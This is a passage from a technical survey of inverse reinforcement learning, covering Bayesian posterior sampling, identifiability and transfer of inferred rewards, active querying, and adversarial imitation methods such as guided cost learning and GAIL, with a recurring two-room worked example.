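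| y − x | Prior | Probability of button 2 | Likelihood of the ten presses | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.00000002 | below 0.000001 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.00098 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.0358 | 0.97 |

More presses in the same proportion would push the posterior probability of 2 towards 1, although the best-fitting value is 2.44. The prior gave 2.44 zero probability, so its posterior probability stays at zero however much data is collected.

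### Confidence and the scale of the reward

Doubling every reward doubles every Q⋆, and halving α then restores the original likelihood. In the two rooms, the choice probabilities depend only on the product α(y − x). If α were 2 and the candidates were −1, 0 and 1, the table would have the same likelihoods and the same posterior. However long we watch, we therefore cannot tell an expert that cares a lot about the rooms but chooses carelessly from one that cares less but chooses carefully.

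*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, once α is fixed, the expert's policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes that move reward among the possible next states. The assumed α therefore sets the scale of the inferred reward.

This doesn't affect which policy is best for the inferred reward, but it matters when somebody combines that reward with another quantity. Suppose the learner must predict whether the expert would accept a bonus of 1.5 per step for staying in Left. The expert should refuse if α is 1 and y − x is 2, but accept if α is 2 and y − x is 1.

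Separating the two requires a different kind of evidence. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) uses a calibration phase, in which a person gives demonstrations or other feedback for a reward chosen by the experimenter. If we set the reward to 1 per step in Right and 0 in Left, and the expert presses button 2 about 71 per cent of the time, then α is 1. Using this value elsewhere assumes that the expert is as careful when pursuing its own goals as when pursuing the experimenter's.

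### Sampling from the posterior

Three candidates fit in a table, but 100 states with ten possible rewards each already give 10¹⁰⁰ candidates. Ramachandran and Amir therefore used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, works as follows:

1. Pick a random reward R from a grid of possible rewards and find its optimal policy π.
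2. Pick one of R's neighbours on the grid, R′, at random.
3. Compute the action values of π under R′.
4. If some action now beats π's choice in some state, π is no longer optimal. Find the new optimal policy by improving π.
5. Move to R′ with probability P(R′ | D) / P(R | D), or with certainty if this ratio exceeds 1. Otherwise stay at R. Go back to step 2.

The average of the rewards visited estimates the posterior mean. The unknown constant in Bayes' theorem cancels in step 5, but the likelihood of R′ still depends on Q⋆, the value of the best possible future under R′, so each iteration requires solving the forward problem. PolicyWalk reduces this computation by reusing the last solution, since a small change in the reward usually leaves the optimal policy the same or nearly the same. In the two-room example, the optimal policy changes only when y − x crosses zero.

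Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps the walk needs to get close to the posterior grows roughly with the square of the number of states N. The proof requires R_max to shrink in proportion to 1/N. They consider this harmless because the rewards can be scaled back up afterwards. But if α stays fixed, smaller rewards imply a more random expert, so each recorded action provides less evidence. If α grows to compensate, the bound becomes exponential in N.

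They compared the method with Ng and Russell's on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states. The experts were imperfect because one had not finished learning and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the true ones and produced better policies. In a second test, on adventure games, a prior that linked the rewards of similar states did better than priors that treated every state separately.

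### Acting on the posterior mean

An agent has to choose one policy, even if it has thousands of possible rewards. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards, so its average over the posterior equals its value under the average reward:

E[ V(s) under R ] = V(s) under E[R], for any fixed policy

Ramachandran and Amir show that the policy with the highest average value over the posterior is the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward. The learner therefore doesn't have to compare every policy under every reward. The result assumes that the transitions are known, that the agent learns nothing more about the reward while acting, and that only the average value matters.

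Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), objected that the posterior mean includes rewards that conflict with the behaviour. Their example is a chain of five states with a reward of 1 at the right end, 0.1 at the left end and 0 in between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, and the other returns to the left end. In the recordings, the expert takes the first action in every state, which is optimal. Yet the optimal policy for the posterior mean takes the second action at the left end. They recommend using the most probable reward instead, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which gives the expert's policy in this example.

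The example is consistent with the theorem. Its posterior gives some probability to rewards under which the expert was making mistakes, and the mean policy performs best on average over that posterior. If we know that the expert never errs, we should raise α. The posterior mean would then agree with the expert, because the rewards that make a given policy optimal satisfy Ng and Russell's linear inequalities, and so does any average of those rewards.

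The restriction to averages is more serious. Suppose the two-room expert made its ten presses while Attic was locked, and Attic is now open. Let x be 0, so the posterior mean of y is 1.95. The recordings contain no information about Attic's reward z, so its posterior is the same as its prior, and the prior alone determines whether an agent that follows the posterior mean stays in Right or moves to Attic. If the prior makes z equally likely to be 5 or −1, its mean is 2 and the agent moves. If the prior makes z equally likely to be 4 or −1, its mean is 1.5 and the agent stays.

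A cautious agent could maximise its average reward over the worst tenth of the posterior, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). Under either prior, this average is −1 per step in Attic and about 1.5 in Right, so the agent stays in Right. This requires a distribution over rewards. Methods that return a single reward depend implicitly on similar assumptions. Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's linear program gives the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. Choi and Kim did the same for versions of maximum margin planning, Syed and Schapire's method and maximum entropy, with Gaussian or uniform priors.

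### Two methods that return one reward

Some later methods kept a probabilistic model of the expert but did not compute a posterior. In *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Vroman (2014) searched for the reward weights that make the recorded actions most probable, which is equivalent to a MAP estimate with a flat prior. The method replaces the maximum in Bellman's equation with an average that favours better actions, which makes the likelihood differentiable, and then uses gradient ascent. Vroman set the confidence parameter α to 0.75. For the same ten presses in the two rooms, this gives y − x = 3.26, compared with 2.44 for α = 1.

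In one illustration, a single observed path crosses a 5 × 5 grid and goes around some puddles. Many shortest paths reach the goal, but the observed one is most probable if puddles are worth less than dry ground, so the method infers that they are. In a comparison of seven algorithms on a 16 × 16 grid, maximum likelihood and Neu and Szepesvári's policy matching did best once there were enough recordings. Vroman avoided Bayesian IRL partly because of the computation that sampling requires.

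*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) drops the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of features. It uses a Gaussian process, which is a prior over functions, to give similar rewards to states with similar features. The method also learns how much each feature counts towards similarity, so it can ignore irrelevant ones.

Their test used a 32 × 32 grid scattered with coloured objects. States near an object of one colour had a negative reward, or a positive one if an object of a second colour was also close. No weighted sum of the distances to the objects can express this. From 16 example paths of eight steps each, the method learned rewards that worked as well as the true one, including on new grids, while maximum entropy with linear rewards did worse. But the method returns only the most probable reward and similarity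 settings, so it does not measure how uncertain the reward is.

### Larger problems

Computation has limited Bayesian IRL from the start. In Choi and Kim's grid experiments, the results table has no entries for the sampler at 576 or 1,024 reward weights, while their search for the MAP estimate handled both. Computation is still heavy in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026), whose sampler sorts recordings from several separate experts by reward while also inferring the rewards and how many there are. Each likelihood evaluation takes 100 rounds of soft value iteration. On a 10 × 10 grid, the sampler separated two kinds of expert perfectly in 134 seconds. Spreading a shorter run over eight processors made it 4.79 times faster, but the score for sorting the recordings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell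 from 0.80 to 0.14 because groups were no longer matched correctly across processors.

One way to avoid the forward problem is to work with optimal action values instead of rewards, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does with its sampler, ValueWalk. Rearranging Bellman's equation gives

R(s, a) = Q⋆(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) × the maximum over b of Q⋆(s′, b)

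Computing Q⋆ from rewards takes many rounds, while computing rewards from Q⋆ takes one. ValueWalk also uses the gradient of the posterior to make longer moves than a random walk could.

Another way is variational inference, which replaces sampling with optimisation. The learner adjusts the parameters of a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, until it is close to the posterior. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) did this with a method called AVRIL, and *MAVRL* (2026) uses the same principle to learn from several types of human feedback at once. AVRIL is overconfident because it ties its distribution over rewards to a single estimate of Q⋆.

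*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. In QVIRL, a neural network outputs a mean and a spread for each optimal action value, and the correlations between these values. The rearranged Bellman equation turns these outputs into a distribution over rewards. The researchers tested it on 100 random 8 × 8 grids with five recordings of five steps each, using ValueWalk as the reference. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100. The worst-tenth figures are averages over the least favourable tenth of ValueWalk's posterior.

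| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | True return, mean policy | Worst tenth, mean policy | Worst tenth, cautious policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 75.4 | 59.9 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 70.8 | 49.0 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −22.2 | −86.3 | 14.0 |

QVIRL's intervals contain the true reward about as often as they should, while AVRIL's miss it almost half the time. The evidence that caution helps is less convincing. QVIRL's cautious policy, which maximises CVaR, gains 0.7 in the worst tenth, well within the standard error of about 3, and its true return falls to 66.9. The policy optimal for the true reward scores only −4.1 in the worst tenth. The recordings cover at most 25 of the 64 states, and this policy doesn't avoid the other states, where the prior allows for large losses.

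QVIRL is also the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. After 20 demonstrations of each Atari game, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives no posterior. No reference posterior exists for these games, so the evidence that QVIRL's uncertainty is accurate comes from the small grids.

### Using the posterior to decide what to do next

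A posterior can show when an inferred reward is not yet safe to use. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, inferred the reward behind language models trained to avoid toxic text. They treated each response as a single action, fixed α, and compared the trained model's responses with those of the original model. They used the data in five rounds, with each round's posterior as the next round's prior. When they trained the original model on the mean reward from round 1, it learned to avoid toxic words by writing repetitive, broken-off text. Rewards from rounds 2 to 5 reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did.

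The posterior narrowed in every round, which Bou and colleagues interpret as falling ambiguity. But a narrow posterior can be wrong if α or the features are wrong. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether data arrive together or in rounds, so splitting the same data into rounds cannot reduce the ambiguity.

The learner can also request the most informative demonstrations. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) let it choose the state from which the expert starts. One of their criteria, Reward-EIG, selects the state whose demonstration is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward most. Another, PAC-EIG, is based only on uncertainty about whether the learner's own actions are close to optimal, so it ignores the exact reward of a state that the learner clearly should avoid.

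An older rule is to request demonstrations in the states where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. This fails when there is a "jail" state that the agent can't leave, because all actions there are equally good and more demonstrations don't make the expert's choice easier to predict. In tests on 16 versions of a grid with a jail, the older rule kept selecting the jail and produced nothing useful, while both new criteria led to an optimal policy within ten demonstrations every time. On a 10 × 10 grid with two possible starting states, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached zero loss by the fiftieth query. On an 8 × 8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, an earlier risk-based rule did about as well as the new ones.

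Bajgar and colleagues also proved a bound on the expected number of queries needed to find a policy whose loss is less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For the two rooms with α = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 310,000. This shows that the process ends, but it is not useful for planning how many queries to make. The bound depends on α and ε only through their product, and the learner must know α. If the assumed α is twice the real one, the real loss can be twice the stated ε.

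*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents uncertainty with confidence sets instead of a posterior, and lets the learner choose the transition rules under which the expert acts. In its experiments, this method learned rewards that transferred as well as those learned by the alternatives, with up to five times fewer demonstrations. In the Attic example, the learner would learn more from a single demonstration with the door open than from any number with it locked.

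## When can the true reward be identified, and when does it transfer?

Identifiability is the extent to which an expert's behaviour would determine the reward if the learner had unlimited recordings, knew the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and had the right model of how the expert chooses. Any remaining doubt about the reward would come from the problem itself rather than from statistical error. For a soft-optimal expert, the behaviour determines the reward except for one number per state. Not knowing these numbers does not affect predictions while the environment stays the same, but it can make predictions about a new environment badly wrong.

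### Potential shaping

Let Φ be a potential, meaning any function that assigns a number to each state. Potential shaping changes the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policies of every MDP unchanged, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra terms add up to

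[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting state's potential remains. No policy can influence that potential, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. A soft-optimal policy doesn't change either, because the value of every action in a state s shifts by the same −Φ(s).

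In the two rooms, let Φ be 0 in Left and 10 in Right. Moving from Left to Right now adds 9 to the reward, but each further step that stays in Right subtracts 1. For an agent that enters Right and stays, the later penalties have a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, which exactly cancels the initial gain.

### One reward for each value function

Cao and colleagues asked which rewards fit a given soft-optimal policy π. Such a policy has the form exp((Q − V)/σ), where σ is the weight on entropy. Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives

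r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where v is the expert's soft value function. Cao and colleagues proved that the policy places no restriction on v. For any function v of the state, the formula gives exactly one reward that has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value function.

To check this, we add γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) to r(s, a), which gives the action values σ log π(a | s) + v(s). The soft Bellman equation then requires v(s) to equal v(s) + σ log Σ π(a | s), which holds because the probabilities sum to 1 and log 1 = 0. The soft Bellman equations have only one solution, so v must be that solution.

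The formula resembles the one for the feasible reward set of an optimal expert, but −σ log π(a | s) replaces the unknown loss ζ for each avoided action. The learner can calculate this term from how often the expert takes each action. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries. The policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. The remaining n numbers, the values of v, are free. For 100 states and 5 actions, the policy supplies 400 of the 500 numbers needed to determine the reward.

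*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result both to Cao and colleagues and to 2002 econometrics work by Magnac and Thesmar. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend it to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. They add that the reward is also unconstrained in states the expert never visits.

### A reward that fails to transfer

Suppose σ is 1 and, in either room, the expert presses button 2 in 90 per cent of cases. Each choice of v gives a different reward that explains this behaviour perfectly.

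| v(Left), v(Right) | Left, button 1 | Left, button 2 | Right, button 1 | Right, button 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −2.30 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| 23.03, 25.47 | 0 | 0 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| 23.03, 23.03 | 0 | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

The first reward is log π. Cao and colleagues point out that a constant v amounts to assuming a myopic expert, who cares about the press itself and not about where it leads. The second reward depends only on the room, and its difference of 2.44 is the same as the one inferred earlier with maximum causal entropy. The third reward is given for pressing button 2.

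If the wiring is swapped, as in the earlier comparison with cloning, log π still gives −0.11 for button 2 and −2.30 for button 1. An agent that maximises this reward therefore behaves like the clone and ends up in Left, while an agent that maximises the room reward goes to Right. If the room reward is the expert's true reward, the first agent, starting in Left, loses 9 × 2.44, or about 22, which is the largest loss possible for any policy.

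The recordings don't show which agent is right. An expert that simply liked button 2 would have behaved the same way under the old wiring, and for that expert the first agent's choice is correct.

Ng, Harada and Russell's result holds in every MDP, but two rewards that differ by shaping give different answers here because the formula for r(s, a) averages the potential over the *old* transitions and attaches the result to the button. Suppose the learner attached the same numbers to destinations instead, with −0.11 for any move that ends in Right and −2.30 for any move that ends in Left. This reward is indistinguishable from log π under the old wiring, but it sends the agent to Right under the new wiring because it is the room reward plus genuine potential shaping.

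### Learning from a second environment

Watching the same expert after the rewiring would show whether it cares about the rooms, in which case it switches to button 1, or about the button, in which case it stays with button 2. Cao and colleagues proved more generally that a reward can be identified up to an added constant from two experts who share it but face different transition rules or discount factors, provided their environments differ enough.

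Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "enough" into a condition that a computer can check. Let v₁ and v₂ be the two experts' unknown value functions. The formula must give the same reward for both experts, so for every state and action

σ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = σ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)

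These equations are linear, and they have 2N unknowns if there are N states. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour in this setting, so one degree of freedom always remains. The experts identify the reward up to that constant exactly when

rank of the blocks [ I − γ₁P¹_a , I − γ₂P²_a ], stacked over all actions a, = 2N − 1

where P¹_a and P²_a are the two environments' transition tables for action a, and the rank is the number of linearly independent rows. For the two rooms before and after the rewiring, the stacked table has four rows and a rank of 3, so the condition holds.

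A change in the expert's patience can also distinguish the two rewards. Suppose the wiring stays the same but the expert's discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5. If the expert cares about the rooms, the benefit of button 2 arrives one step later and now counts for less, so it presses button 2 only 77 per cent of the time. If it cares about the button, the figure stays at 90 per cent.

In 100 randomly generated environments with 18 states and 5 actions, Rolland and colleagues found a rank of 35 every time, one less than twice the number of states. They also recovered the reward on a grid of 100 squares from two experts whose moves went astray with different probabilities, and separately from two experts with different discount factors.

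Their theory assumes access to the experts' exact policies. When the policies are estimated, the recovered reward can be useless even if the rank condition holds, because similar environments give nearly redundant equations that magnify small errors. In the two rooms, discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89 satisfy the condition, but the less patient expert presses button 2 in 89.8 per cent of cases and the other in 90 per cent. This difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 150,000 presses from each expert. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, about 65 presses each are enough.

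Some rewards cannot be identified however many experts we observe. Rolland and colleagues proved this for environments with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, which depends only on its own past. A bonus for sunny days adds the same amount to every policy's total reward, so it doesn't affect any expert's choices and can't be inferred from them.

For the same reason, such a bonus doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict behaviour. Rolland and colleagues therefore gave a weaker condition for transfer. Every reward that fits the first two experts produces an optimal policy in a third environment exactly when observing an expert there would not narrow the set of possible rewards further. They tested this on a grid with wind. The reward was never identifiable, but after four experts with different wind patterns, further experts gave no more information about it. An agent trained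 on the recovered reward behaved optimally under a wind pattern that none of the experts had faced.

Rolland and colleagues found the same in an economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. The rank was 552, below the required 799, but two experts with productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04 were still enough to predict the firm's behaviour with shocks of size 0.6. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, the two experts identified it exactly, with no unknown constant. This requires knowing the right features in advance.

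### Assumptions that replace a second expert

If the reward depends only on the state, one expert may be enough to identify it. In the two rooms, the logarithm of the odds of button 2 over button 1 must then equal 0.9 × (v(Right) − v(Left)). This value doesn't depend on the agent's current room, so the odds must be the same in both rooms. The assumption is therefore partly testable, since an expert that presses button 2 90 per cent of the time in Left and 60 per cent in Right can't have a reward that depends only on the room.

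When a state-only reward exists, Cao and colleagues proved that one expert's behaviour identifies it up to a constant if the transitions meet a condition: a function of the next state must be constant if the choice of action never affects its average. This condition fails, for example, if every action in a daytime state leads to a night-time state and every action in a night-time state leads to a daytime state. Adding 1 to the reward of every daytime state and subtracting 1/γ from that of every night-time state then has no effect on behaviour. Some adversarial methods rely on state-only rewards for transfer.

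A deadline can also help identify the reward. Suppose the expert knows how many presses remain and gets nothing for where it ends up. If it cares about the rooms, it is indifferent on the last press and chooses each button half of the time. If it cares about button 2, it keeps pressing that button 90 per cent of the time, including on the last press. Cao and colleagues proved that such changes in behaviour near the deadline identify the reward up to a constant, provided the final reward is known and the reward doesn't change over time. The actions must also be varied enough, and the expert must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps.

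*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, treats an unknown constant added to the reward at every step as harmless only when the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. For example, a traveller who loses 1 per step until arrival wants to arrive quickly. If we add 2 to every step, the traveller gains 1 per step and would rather never arrive.

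### Judging ambiguity by the intended use

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the reward doesn't have to be unique if every candidate gives the same answer to the question at hand. They treat both the data and the intended use as functions of the reward. A data source f turns a reward into what the learner observes, such as a soft-optimal policy. A use g turns a reward into what somebody wants to compute, such as the set of optimal policies. The ambiguity is harmless if, for any two rewards,

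f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

The answer therefore depends on both the source of the data and how the reward will be used. Skalse and Abate worked it out for the standard models of the expert. In the table, "optimal expert" means one that reveals every optimal action in each state, including ties.

| Intended use | Soft-optimal expert | Optimal expert |
|---|---|---|
| Find the optimal policies in the same environment | harmless | harmless |
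| Rank all policies in the same environment | harmless | harmful, except in trivial cases |
| Find the optimal policies under other transition rules | harmful | harmful |
| Find the optimal policies under another discount factor | harmful | harmful |

The Attic example shows why the second row differs. The optimal expert's choices never showed whether it preferred Left or Attic. A soft-optimal expert might press the button for Right 90 per cent of the time, Left 8 per cent and Attic 2 per cent. Its rare choices show that it prefers Left to Attic, and by how much.

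Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the state and action, which reveals a second kind of freedom. The learner can move reward among the possible next states as long as the average stays the same, and it can assign any reward to a move that never happens. Under the original wiring, pressing button 2 in Left never leads back to Left, so the learner can't infer the reward for that move from the behaviour. After the rewiring, pressing button 2 in Left does lead back to Left.

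Their negative results hold however small the change in the environment. They measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way. After any change in the transition rules, some pairs of rewards compatible with the old behaviour are at the maximum distance of 1. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, unless actions have no effect on what happens next.

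For example, suppose the room reward is shaped with a potential of 300 in Left and 0 in Right, using the old discount factor of 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.89, the extra terms no longer cancel, and each arrival in Left brings an additional 0.01 × 300 = 3. Under the original reward, arriving in Right is worth only 0.89 × 2.44 = 2.17 more than arriving in Left, so the agent now prefers Left.

This is a worst case. It needs a potential more than 100 times as large as the difference between the rooms, so a learner that penalises large rewards would be unlikely to pick it. The theorems show that the data alone can't guarantee transfer, but they don't show how often transfer fails in practice.

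### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists face the problem of transfer when they predict the effects of untried policies. Rawat and Rust cite Robert Lucas's 1976 argument for basing such predictions on structural models. People change their decision rules when circumstances change, so a summary of their old rules is not enough.

To get a unique reward, economists often normalise it, for example by setting the reward of one action to zero in every state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) proves that this selects exactly one of the compatible rewards. More generally, fixing any weighted average of the reward over actions in each state is enough. Putting all the weight on one action and setting the average to zero gives the usual normalisation, while equal weights with an average of zero make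 the rewards in each state sum to zero.

Setting button 1's reward to zero gives the third row of the two-room table. With this reward, the agent keeps pressing button 2 after the rewiring. That prediction is correct if button 1 earns the same in both rooms, but wrong if the expert cares about the rooms, because button 1 then earns 2.44 more in Right than in Left. In that case, fixing button 1's reward at 0 in Left and 2.44 in Right would have given the second row and the correct prediction. The normalisation is therefore an assumption about the expert that the expert's behaviour can't confirm. It can be reasonable when the action set to zero is an outside option, such as buying nothing.

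Other predictions don't depend on the normalisation. Van der Laan and colleagues show that all compatible rewards give the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition rules and the discount factor stay the same. Starting in Left, always pressing button 2 earns 21.97 more than always pressing button 1 under the room reward. Under log π, the totals are −1.05 and −23.03, and the difference is again 21.97. Van der Laan and colleagues use this result to estimate such differences, with valid confidence intervals, without assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features.

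The result also applies when an option is removed, which matters in practice. The expert in the earlier example chooses Right 90 per cent of the time, Left 8 per cent and Attic 2 per cent. If button 2 were removed, so that Right was no longer available, then under every compatible reward the expert would choose Left 80 per cent of the time and Attic 20 per cent.

Now suppose button 2 stays but no longer works, so pressing it leaves the agent where it is. Like the previous change, this locks the door to Right, but it also alters the transition rules. An agent in Attic that maximises log π keeps pressing the broken button and never leaves, while an agent with the room reward goes to Left.

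### Choosing one representative reward

Several recent proposals choose a single reward from the compatible ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses a normalisation similar to that of van der Laan and colleagues. The user supplies an anchor function that fixes the average reward in each state, and an equation with only one solution then determines the rest.

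*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the finite-horizon version of Cao and colleagues' formula and uses priors on the reward's sparsity and rank to select one. Sparsity, which Ng and Russell's linear program also favours, can't distinguish the room reward from the button reward in the two-room example, because each has two zeros among its four entries and no compatible reward has more.

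A third approach averages over the set of compatible rewards. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* takes the centre of a bounded part of that set. It bounds values and advantages instead of rewards, so that no policy gets more weight than another merely because more rewards explain it. For a soft-optimal expert with policy π, the centre is log π, up to rescaling. For a deterministic optimal expert, the centre in each state the expert visits is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action.

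The centre is easy to estimate because it requires only the expert's policy, not the transition probabilities. But log π is also the reward that led the agent to the wrong room after the rewiring. The paper reports a similar result in a 10 × 10 grid, where the arrow actions in the new environment move the agent in the opposite direction from the expert's environment. The learned policies mostly repeated the expert's actions anyway.

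Whether this counts as a success depends on whether the expert cared about the actions or the destinations. Equal weighting of policies doesn't show which one mattered, and it may no longer hold once the transition rules change. The paper proves that the best policy for log π is also best for the expert's true reward, but only in the environment where the expert acted.

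## How does adversarial training extend the method to large problems?

Maximum entropy IRL requires computing the partition function Z, which is the sum of exp(reward) over all paths, and solving the forward problem. Both are easy in the two-room example but impractical in large problems. For a robot arm, the state consists of joint angles and speeds, the actions are motor torques, and nobody knows the exact transition probabilities when the hand touches an object. No computer can list all the arm's paths, and solving the forward problem even once is hard.

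### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated Z from a sample of paths. They work with costs, which are negative rewards, but the formulas here use rewards. If the learner draws M paths τ₁, …, τ_M from a distribution q, then

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)

where R(τ) is the total reward of path τ. This technique is importance sampling. Dividing by q corrects for the fact that some paths turn up in the sample more often than others. The estimate is right on average for any q that can produce every path, but its accuracy depends heavily on q.

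In the earlier example with two presses, each step in Right multiplied a path's weight by 9. The four paths have weights of 81, 9, 9 and 1, so Z is 100. If q gives each path a probability of 1/4, a single sampled path gives an estimate of Z of 324, 36, 36 or 4. These average 100, but none is close to it. If q instead matches the model's probabilities of 81, 9, 9 and 1 per cent, every path gives exactly 100, so one sample is enough. With 20 presses, uniform sampling needs about 2 million paths to reduce the standard error to 10 per cent of Z, while sampling from the model still needs only one.

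The best q is therefore the soft-optimal policy for the current reward, which is the solution to the forward problem. Finn and colleagues approach it gradually by training a policy and a reward together. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record some paths.
2. Change the reward to make the demonstrations more probable, using all the paths recorded so far to estimate Z.
3. Improve the policy a little for the new reward plus an entropy bonus.

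The third step never solves the forward problem completely, and it doesn't require the transition probabilities because the learner fits a simple local model of them to its latest paths. The reward was a neural network that took the robot's raw state as input, so nobody had to design features. The network had up to 16,000 parameters in the simulated tests. To prevent overfitting, Finn and colleagues penalised rewards that changed abruptly along a path or failed to rise steadily during a demonstration.

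A PR2 robot used the method to learn to put a plate in a dish rack and to pour almonds into a cup. People gave 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task by guiding the robot's arm. The resulting policy placed the plate correctly every time and succeeded in 84.7 per cent of pours. An earlier method, which also estimated Z from samples but did not adapt q, succeeded in 0 per cent of placements and 10 per cent of pours.

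The rewards were less reusable than the policies. When Finn and colleagues trained a new policy on the finished reward, it still placed the plate every time, but the success rate at pouring fell to 34 per cent. They concluded that for complex skills the learned reward explains the demonstrations only locally, and pointed out that one can keep the policy and discard the reward.

### Matching occupancy measures

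If only the policy matters, the learner may not need to infer a reward at all. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, developed this idea using the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π), summing over all time steps t

Here P(sₜ = s | π) is the probability that the agent is in state s at time t. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the feature expectations are the occupancy measure.

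Suppose the expert in the two rooms starts in Left and presses button 2 90 per cent of the time. It spends 1.9 discounted steps in Left and 8.1 in Right. Its occupancy measure is 0.19 for button 1 and 1.71 for button 2 in Left, and 0.81 and 7.29 in Right. Dividing 1.71 by 1.9 recovers the 90 per cent probability of pressing button 2 in Left. An occupancy measure therefore determines the policy in every state that the policy visits.

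Ho and Ermon start from maximum causal entropy IRL, let the reward be any function of state and action, and subtract a penalty ψ(r) to prevent overfitting:

maximise over r: Σ ρ_E(s, a) r(s, a) − max over π of [ H(π) + Σ ρ_π(s, a) r(s, a) ] − ψ(r)

The first term is the expert's value under r, and the second is the highest value plus entropy that any policy achieves. Once the learner has found r, it runs reinforcement learning on r to get a policy. Ho and Ermon proved that the two stages together produce the policy that solves

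minimise over π: ψ\*(ρ_E − ρ_π) − H(π), where ψ\*(d) = max over r of [ Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) − ψ(r) ]

The proof treats the problem as a zero-sum game between the reward and the policy. As in Syed and Schapire's game, the order of moves does not affect the outcome, so the policy can be chosen first. The reward then appears only inside ψ\*, which measures how far the learner's occupancy measure is from the expert's. The learner can reduce this distance directly, without first finding a reward and solving the forward problem for it. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) starts from the same result.

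The penalty ψ determines how the learner measures its distance from the expert. With no penalty, the reward could magnify any difference without limit, so the occupancy measures must match exactly. This is a bad rule when the recordings are finite, because it forbids every state-action pair that the expert happened not to visit. If ψ allows only rewards that are weighted sums of features, with a weight vector of length at most 1, the result is Abbeel and Ng's feature matching with an entropy bonus. That works in large problems, but it can fail to imitate the expert if the designer chose the wrong features.

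### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that turns the distance into a classification problem. A classifier called the discriminator takes a state-action pair and outputs D(s, a), its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the expert and not from the learner. (Ho and Ermon label the two sides the other way round.) The distance is the highest value that any discriminator can achieve for

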